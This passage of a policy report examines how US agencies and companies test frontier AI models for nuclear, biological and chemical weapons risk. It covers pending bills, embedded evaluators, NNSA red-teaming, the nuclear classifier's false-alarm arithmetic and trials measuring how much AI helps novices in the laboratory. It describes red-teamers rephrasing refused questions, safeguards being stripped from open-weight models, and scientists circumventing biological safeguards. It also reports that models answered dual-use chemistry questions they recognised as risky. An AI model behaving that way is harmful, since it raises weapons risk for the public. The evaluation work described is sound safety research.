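Companies also have secrets to protect. A competitor that obtained a model's weights would get the results of a very expensive training run almost for free. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that companies that cooperate may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority can go to prison, and agencies can refuse public requests for confidential business information. Under one common kind of research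 agreement, a federal laboratory can also keep results confidential for up to five years.

Technical measures probably reassure companies more than these laws do. The model can run on a machine that has no internet connection, is open to only a few users and records everything they copy. This protects both the company's model weights and the questions the government asks the model.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

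Companies give this access voluntarily, and a developer that expects bad results has the most reason to refuse. Only five developers appear in the announcements of 2024 and May 2026, and Meta is not among them. According to the Congressional Research Service, voluntary access can leave gaps if a major developer declines, if the government defines too narrowly which models it wants to see, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

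The government can act even without a testing law. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. But officials can act only on dangers they know about, and they usually learn of those from the developer.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most direct proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme of tests, some of them classified, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Those that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's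 *S. 2938*.

The bill would solve two problems. It covers the highest level of technical access, whereas the present agreements leave the level to negotiation, and it puts the models in the department that already has the nuclear secrets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for governing AI and a way for the government to keep up with a fast-changing field. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) is more critical, noting that the bill provides no new money and calling the duty to supply information, which is backed by fines, "a de facto regulatory scheme".

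That description seems fair, though supporters might not see it as an objection. A more serious fault is that the department would receive code and weights from several companies but no new funds to pay people to examine them.

The bill was still in committee a year later, when AI agents hacked into public websites and its sponsors asked for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). That month, other senators were discussing a different draft bill, which would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care and let the commerce secretary demand proof of it, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let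 the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

One of the state measures at stake is in Massachusetts, where the Senate voted in July to require independent evaluations of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version has no such requirement. The bill will die if negotiators don't reach an agreement by 5 January 2027.

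In early October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A week later she and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House with a request that needed no new powers. They wanted the Commerce AI center, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently, with qualified private testers supplementing their work. They also wanted the center to have enough money and expertise to keep pace with new models (summarised in Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

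Some of the companies also want testing to be mandatory. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such tests with those for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

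Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went further, proposing that government agencies, private organisations they license, or both test every frontier model for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for loss of human control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, adds that officials could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. They would have to follow a set legal process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei mainly argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because a single careless company could endanger everyone. He also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one.

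*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. He argued that the costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them but companies that make many small custom models cannot. Anthropic would certainly find compliance easier than a new competitor would. But the spending and revenue thresholds in its June proposal would exempt nearly all start-ups, which addresses much of the complaint about cost. The exemption creates a different problem, because small models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards.

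Delay is a harder objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing by the Commerce AI center. Under the proposal, the center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the center's capacity to finish tests on time.

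If five developers each release a major model every two months, they release 30 a year. If the center has two teams that each need a month per model, it can test 24 of them. Without a deadline, six models would be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last of them would wait three months. With a deadline, about six models a year would be released without a complete test. A third team would solve the problem and would cost far less than the delay.

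The House speaker, Mike Johnson, has warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump has called talk of AI taking over the world a hoax. Many opponents also fear that China would catch up while American companies waited for approval. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights, so his plan depends on several other policies working.

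Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Columbia University professor Steven Cohen, who expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes, and University of Michigan professor Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

A law would add the most where a developer refuses to cooperate. The best version would specify the level of access, set a deadline and pay for enough testers to meet it. None of the proposals above is known to do all three. If Congress can agree on only one, funding testers would help immediately because it would improve the tests that companies already accept.

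### Private evaluators inside the companies

While Congress debates, two companies have given private testers access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

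OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed a scope for each. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's arrangement includes more organisations, but METR's role at Anthropic is broader. An evaluator with employee-like access can follow up unexpected problems that one with a fixed scope may miss.

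Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and the company could end the arrangement. Private evaluators are well placed to judge how a company builds and controls its models, but they lack the government's access to Restricted Data and foreign intelligence, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct.

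### Open-weight models

Federal testers can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and install it in a classified laboratory without asking permission or signing an agreement. Outside researchers can repeat the unclassified tests on the same model, which is rarely possible with a company's private version.

Unless the developer of an open-weight model offers an early copy, testers can start only after release, when everyone else has the model too. If they find a danger then, nobody can recall the copies. Tests on the leading closed models can give agencies some advance notice to prepare defences, because open-weight models have tended to reach similar abilities later.

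## Assessing nuclear and radiological risk

In the 1960s a federal laboratory tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Evaluators now ask a similar question about people with help from an AI model, and the experiment is still useful evidence of what people can do without one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Four countries had nuclear weapons in early 1964, and American analysts worried about how many more would get them. They called the unknown next one the "Nth country". That May, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to take the role of that country. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. All three had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's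 *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

The physicists' task was to produce a credible design for a weapon powerful enough to change a small country's relations with its neighbours. They could use published literature, unclassified computing and technical support, but no classified information. They still needed security clearances, because any design they produced would automatically be Restricted Data. They communicated only in writing with the committee that monitored them, because a colleague's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have revealed whether they were on the right track. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute which publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

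The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which the physicists handed in a design that nobody built. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been roughly as large as the one at Hiroshima.

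By the 1960s, secrecy alone could no longer stop a capable team from designing a basic weapon. But the three physicists who designed one were unusually capable. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had Livermore's computers and library, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos during the Second World War did not.

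The experiment could not show whether a small country could make the weapon. The physicists assumed their imaginary country already had laboratories and a weapons factory, and the report treated plutonium as an expense. It estimated that plants to produce the plutonium would typically cost $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year, whereas the design took about three person-years.

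Manufacturing also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a job and working with others who know it. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding was much harder.

### Why material matters more than information

Fissile material, mainly plutonium or highly enriched uranium, sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive calls access to it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI model can give advice but cannot supply the material. Producing it requires large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard existing stocks.

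A hypothetical terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of making a working weapon, so its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If an AI model raises the 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. But even perfect advice on making the weapon cannot raise it above 1 in 1,000 unless the model also helps the group get the material.

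A government that already has the material does not face this limit, and the same model raises its chance from 10% to 50%. The same test result can therefore be a modest concern with one user and a serious one with another, so evaluators need intelligence about who has material, or is close to having it, to interpret the result.

The need for nuclear material also affects what agencies should test. An AI model could score very well on weapons physics and still not enable anyone who lacks material to build a weapon. A test that covers only design would also miss a model that is poor at physics but good at helping someone evade the controls on nuclear materials and equipment.

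Radiological weapons require much less expertise than nuclear weapons, and the material is easier to get because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources. The likely harm is far smaller, mostly contamination, fear and an expensive clean-up. Because expertise is less of a barrier, better locks on hospital sources may reduce the risk more than any change to an AI model.

### How NNSA tests a model

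NNSA does not publish its tests, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, listed their main parts: automated evaluations, red-teaming by people, and tests of modified models.

In an automated evaluation, software puts a set of questions to the model and scores its answers against a key, so staff can repeat the test on every new model and compare the results. A good set would range from textbook physics to matters that only weapons designers know. If a model's score drops sharply on questions that go beyond the textbooks, it has probably learned only what is public. If it keeps scoring well, either secret information has leaked into its training data or the model has worked out the answers itself. NNSA would need to know which, because a leak points to a security failure that could also help people who never use the model.

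In red-teaming, experts act as persistent users to find out what someone could get from a long conversation with a model, which a fixed list of questions cannot show. They rephrase questions that the model refuses, correct its mistakes and combine its answers.

Livermore's managers did not let their physicists see any reaction to an idea, even a raised eyebrow, but a chatbot comments on every idea a user suggests. Even a model with no secret knowledge could save a weapons programme time by picking out the best of several published ideas, or waste the programme's time by confidently recommending a bad one. Red-teamers who know the right answer can tell whether the model's recommendation is good, but a company's own testers often cannot.

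Testing modified models accounts for adversaries who can alter a model as well as question it. A government that had stolen a model or downloaded an open-weight one could train it further on its own research. NNSA can imitate this by fine-tuning a copy. If the training examples include Restricted Data, the copy would presumably become classified too and could not leave the laboratory.

All of these results must be compared with a baseline, because evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they already had. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that skilled people can make substantial progress with a library. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, while a physicist with a search engine gets 65 right in a week. The model adds only five correct answers, but it saves the physicist most of a week, and a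 test for leaked secrets alone would not detect that saving.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes how experts score a model's help with chemical and biological weapons from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model adds nothing useful to textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 means it offers rare insights that few experts could provide. Evaluators could use the same scale for nuclear risk, but the graders would need security clearances to recognise help that deserves a 4.

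Tests with secret questions also need secure computers. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for information classified up to Secret Restricted Data. NNSA describes the system as part of its digital modernization, not as a test site for commercial models, but evaluators could use a similar system for such tests.

### What is public about the results

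The best-documented tests are of Anthropic's Claude models. NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. In its later account of the work, Anthropic does not disclose how often the models gave dangerous answers or how they compared with a search engine.

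System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, provide limited information about nuclear risk. In its December 2024 card for the o1 model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had assessed nuclear and radiological risk using only unclassified information. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long and has sections on chemical and biological weapons, hacking and autonomy, but none on nuclear weapons.

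The model card may omit nuclear results because NNSA tested the model and classified the results, or Anthropic may consider the risk low because nuclear material is hard to obtain. Readers cannot tell from the card whether the model passed an evaluation of nuclear risk or was never evaluated.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA have published more about a safeguard that came out of the red-teaming. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and it separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

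After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that let uncleared staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Neither side could show the other its best test material, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts that resembled examples from NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic then revised its approach and repeated the process.

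In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

All of the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test set, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts.

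Classifying all 80 harmless prompts correctly is encouraging but does not prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on a set of 80 about one time in 20. The prompts may also have been easier than real conversations. The classifier and the test both came from NNSA's view of what a dangerous conversation looks like, so a classifier that did well on the test might still miss an attacker who behaves differently.

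Anthropic then tried the classifier on some real conversations with Claude. It caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. During events in the Middle East, it also wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified those as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

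Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since put the partnership in doubt. In early 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

In October, Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on its designation as a supply-chain risk (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude or helps to update the classifier. If it has stopped, the country's nuclear experts have lost contact with one of the leading developers over a dispute unrelated to the quality of the tests.

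### When harmful conversations are very rare

Almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but in real use almost no conversations are. This changes what a flag means.

If 100 out of 10 million conversations were harmful (the true number is not public), the classifier would catch about 95 of them and miss about 5 at the stated detection rate. The number of false flags would depend on the false-alarm rate, which the test could not measure precisely.

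| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.7% (still consistent with the test) | 95 | 370,000 | 0.03% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Most people ask Claude about things like computer code or emails, which are much less likely to trigger a nuclear classifier than the nuclear topics in the test. But even if the classifier wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in 1,000, more than 99% of its flags are false.

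For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, Anthropic would need to run it on more than 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because, in this example, a useless classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

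### What this means for reviewers

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and each flag takes five minutes to check, reviewers need about 840 hours for all of them. That is around five months of work for one person, or about nine hours for each harmful conversation found, which seems reasonable for nuclear weapons. At 1%, reviewers would need nearly 90 hours for each harmful conversation, and the company would need a much larger team or a better filter.

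A second automated check, like the one Anthropic used on the news conversations, can reduce the work considerably. If it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, the 10,000 false flags shrink to 100 and the 95 correct ones to about 85. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and one person can check them in about two days. But the two systems together miss about 15 of the 100 harmful conversations, up from 5, and they will miss more if both tend to make the same mistakes.

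Boredom is also a problem. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too. Managers can slip known harmful examples into the queue to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

Most flags are likely to be false, so a flag alone should not be enough to close someone's account or report them to the police. Many of the people flagged will be students, engineers and journalists. Holding a conversation for review does them little harm, but blocking it automatically could stop a student from doing their coursework.

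Reviewers without a clearance may also not know whether Claude's answer was correct, even if they can recognise a warning sign on NNSA's list. Sending the conversation to NNSA would help, but it would give the government a private conversation that is probably innocent. The company could first remove the user's name and send only the technical part.

Even a correct flag is usually better evidence of intent than of capability, because the user almost certainly has no fissile material. It may be most useful as a lead for investigators, who can find out whether the user is also trying to get fissile material.

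### Checking tests that have to stay secret

Outsiders can check the arithmetic above because Anthropic published its figures. The Federation of American Scientists objects that they have to trust NNSA's red-teaming without being able to check it. An agency could write easy questions, or play down a bad result for a company it works with, without the public knowing.

NNSA has good reason to keep the questions secret. Even without the answers, they would show a foreign programme which problems weapons scientists consider important and where the published literature falls short. Publishing them would also spoil the test, since developers might train their next models on them, deliberately or not.

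NNSA could still publish other information about its tests. After the Nth Country Experiment, the government treated the physicists' success, and their use of only public sources, as unclassified. This let the public learn something important about the spread of nuclear weapons without helping anyone build one. NNSA could publish which models it tested, how long it had, whether it tested them with safeguards removed, and whether the developer fixed any problems. If a model turned out to be dangerous, NNSA could wait to publish until the fix was in place, so that attackers would not learn which model to use.

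The Energy Department's record suggests that it sometimes keeps too much secret. The National Security Archive thinks reviewers probably censored too much of a later report on the experiment. It has appealed, arguing that they may have withheld information the department had already released in an earlier report.

An independent check is also possible without publishing the questions. Los Alamos could write and grade a second set without seeing Livermore's, and the two laboratories could compare their conclusions. GAO auditors with the right clearances could examine the records and report publicly on whether the tests were sound.

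Incomplete reporting, as well as secrecy, can make tests hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was and compared the card with those from OpenAI and Google. Developers could immediately make their unclassified nuclear tests easier to check, for example by publishing the number of harmless prompts alongside the false-alarm rate.

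## Assessing biological and chemical risk

Evaluators of nuclear risk can rely on the shortage of fissile material, a barrier that good advice does not remove. Biological and chemical weapons have no barrier as dependable, so help from an AI model could matter more. That help is also harder to measure, because success depends on hands-on skill as well as knowledge.

### Why it is harder than the nuclear case

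Pathogens occur in nature and reproduce, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment for working with them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material but cannot do the same with biological materials. Many dangerous chemicals also have industrial uses. Good advice could therefore help a group that can easily get its materials more than it would help the terrorists in the earlier nuclear example.

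Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is also public. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and researchers publish most of what they learn about disease so that others can develop vaccines and drugs. NNSA can check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons go beyond the textbooks, but in biology a model could be dangerous even if it only finds, explains and combines published work.

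That leaves skill as one of the main barriers. Beginners usually pick up tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye, from a colleague in the lab. Much of the research on AI and biological weapons is about whether a model can teach them this instead.

The same skills are also used in medicine. An AI model that refused every question about how viruses infect cells would be of little use to people developing treatments, and the wording of a question rarely shows why someone is asking it.

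A chemical weapon harms only the people the chemical reaches, so an attacker needs enough of it and a way to deliver it. Because a contagious pathogen can spread far from where someone releases it, the worst epidemic would probably harm far more people than the worst chemical attack.

### The National Academies' framework

In 2018 the National Academies published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a report for the Defense Department on the dangers of engineering living things. Its framework for assessing those dangers has four factors.

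| Factor | What the assessor asks | A reason to worry less |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Is it easy, cheap and reliable? | Only a few laboratories can make it work |
| Usability as a weapon | Could someone produce and deliver enough of it, with predictable effects? | Nobody can predict what the product will do |
| Demands on the actor | How much expertise, money and space does it take? | It takes a large, skilled team |
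| Potential for mitigation | Could the authorities prevent, notice and trace an attack, and treat the victims? | Hospitals already have an effective treatment |

The committee used the factors to compare technologies, relying on expert judgement rather than probabilities. It ranked re-creating known viruses among the greatest concerns. It ranked inventing entirely new pathogens lower, because biologists did not know how to design one that would work.

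AI can affect all four factors. A chatbot mainly reduces the demands on the actor, while a design tool could make a product more usable as a weapon. AI could also improve mitigation. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science Technology Challenges* lists early detection and attribution of biological threats among the problems the department wants AI to help solve.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), also for the Defense Department, covers AI-enabled biological tools, which learn from biological data rather than mainly from ordinary text. In *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, Fuller (2025) describes the report's aim as getting the benefits of these tools while minimising misuse. The committee found the tools could design fairly simple molecules but not a new virus. They were also poor at predicting how a pathogen causes disease, according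 to a University of Virginia blog post also titled *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). People would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

The committee treated new data as the best early sign of new abilities, according to the blog post *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures worked out by experiment, as the National Academies note. Few other areas of biology have such good data. The committee therefore preferred an "if-then" approach over blanket restrictions (*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025)). Officials would agree in advance to take certain precautions if a certain dataset or ability appears.

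The committee's finding about new viruses was out of date within months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the model's makers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Designing a dangerous human virus would be much harder.

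### What written tests can measure

Most evidence about chatbots comes from written tests, because evaluators can quickly repeat them on each new model. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first test from a partnership between the company Scale AI and the Commerce AI center, which chose the subject. Scale released the test's results on 28 October 2026. It keeps the questions private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

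Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best models got about 67%. Scale's research lead was more surprised by the models' willingness to answer than by their scores. Even when a model recognised that a question might have harmful uses, it usually answered. Models also did not refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low.

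With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 67% is only about four percentage points. But the score does not measure uplift, since a beginner with a search engine might get many of the same questions right. It also does not show whether the beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators start with a particular actor and the tools that actor already has, so that they can then ask which obstacle the model removes.

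Written tests also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many biology questions no longer separate them. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks, so an average over all the questions could hide the most important progress.

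A written test can measure uplift by comparing people's scores with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on eight sets of biosecurity tasks that people could complete on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet.

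The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The novices were evidently not making full use of the models' abilities, so the uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of AI's biological capabilities and risks, which it called the first of its kind. Romero-Severson and colleagues published a pilot study in December 2025 that appears to have come out of that work. They asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory biology experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with safe materials. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet.

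On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After second attempts, the paper reports totals of four and three, but its description of those attempts accounts for a total of only two successes in the internet group, so the second comparison is hard to use.

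The observers also helped people who got stuck, which made the procedure easier than it would be for someone working alone. The pilot's more useful findings come from what the observers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The pilot used a text version, which seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

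Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test needs a task that few people can complete without AI. Otherwise the groups with and without AI both succeed, and the test cannot measure uplift. They also recommended dividing the task into stages that people can attempt separately, so that someone who fails an early stage still provides evidence about the later ones.

### The randomised trial

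Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. In the first, 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

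Participants worked without technical guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated the stages of making a virus, using one not known to cause disease. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the people who scored the results did not know which participants had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, partly funded the study and advised on its design but did not control it.

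Success meant completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, so the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result does not rule out that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the people who gave up and is one of several the researchers made.

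The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. After the trial, the researchers built a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% chance that the true effect is positive.

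Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How a trial can miss a real effect

Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete the task without AI, and that AI doubles this to 10%. In a trial with 20 people in each group, on average one person would succeed without AI and two with it. This difference is so small that in about 39% of such trials, the AI group would do no better than the other group by chance.

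Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If nobody in the internet group succeeded, at least five people in the AI group would have to succeed for the result to be significant. Across all possible results, the trial would detect the doubling only about 2% of the time. It would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

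Hong and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%, which were also far too high. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

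The trial makes a very large uplift for beginners unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, so it does not show that the models were harmless. It also shows a difficulty with the Los Alamos advice, since a task that few people can complete without AI may also be too hard for nearly everyone who has it. Scoring the stages separately helps with both problems.

### Why the results differ

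| Study | What people did | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of tasks on a computer | Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | A three-day laboratory procedure, with help when stuck | 3 of 5 finished with AI on the first attempt, 1 of 5 without | A gap this large would arise by chance about 26% of the time |
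| Hong and colleagues | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, without technical guidance | 4 of 77 finished the core tasks with AI, 5 of 76 without | The ratio could be 0.24 to 2.62 |

These results are compatible because a model can greatly improve a beginner's written answers without helping as much with lab work, where one mistake can ruin days of work. Beginners may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. In the large trial, models often gave incorrect answers about which materials to use, and people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

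A trained biologist would notice more of these mistakes and ask better questions, so trials with beginners cannot rule out a larger benefit for experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people it described as working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm.

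The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The Los Alamos pilot used o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. The large trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, and by September 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

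An agency making a decision about a current model should use written tests to find out quickly what has changed. If the model does much better on difficult practical questions, the agency should not take reassurance from a 2025 trial. It could run a shorter laboratory study of the stages where beginners previously failed, and include some trained participants.

### Homeland Security's 2024 report

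In April 2024, Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which has since declined, finished the study that Biden's 2023 order required, and it published the study in June. The office concluded that AI could make it easier for malicious actors to find information about chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It also worried that "cloud labs", where customers order experiments remotely and machines carry them out, could reduce the need for laboratory access and skill.

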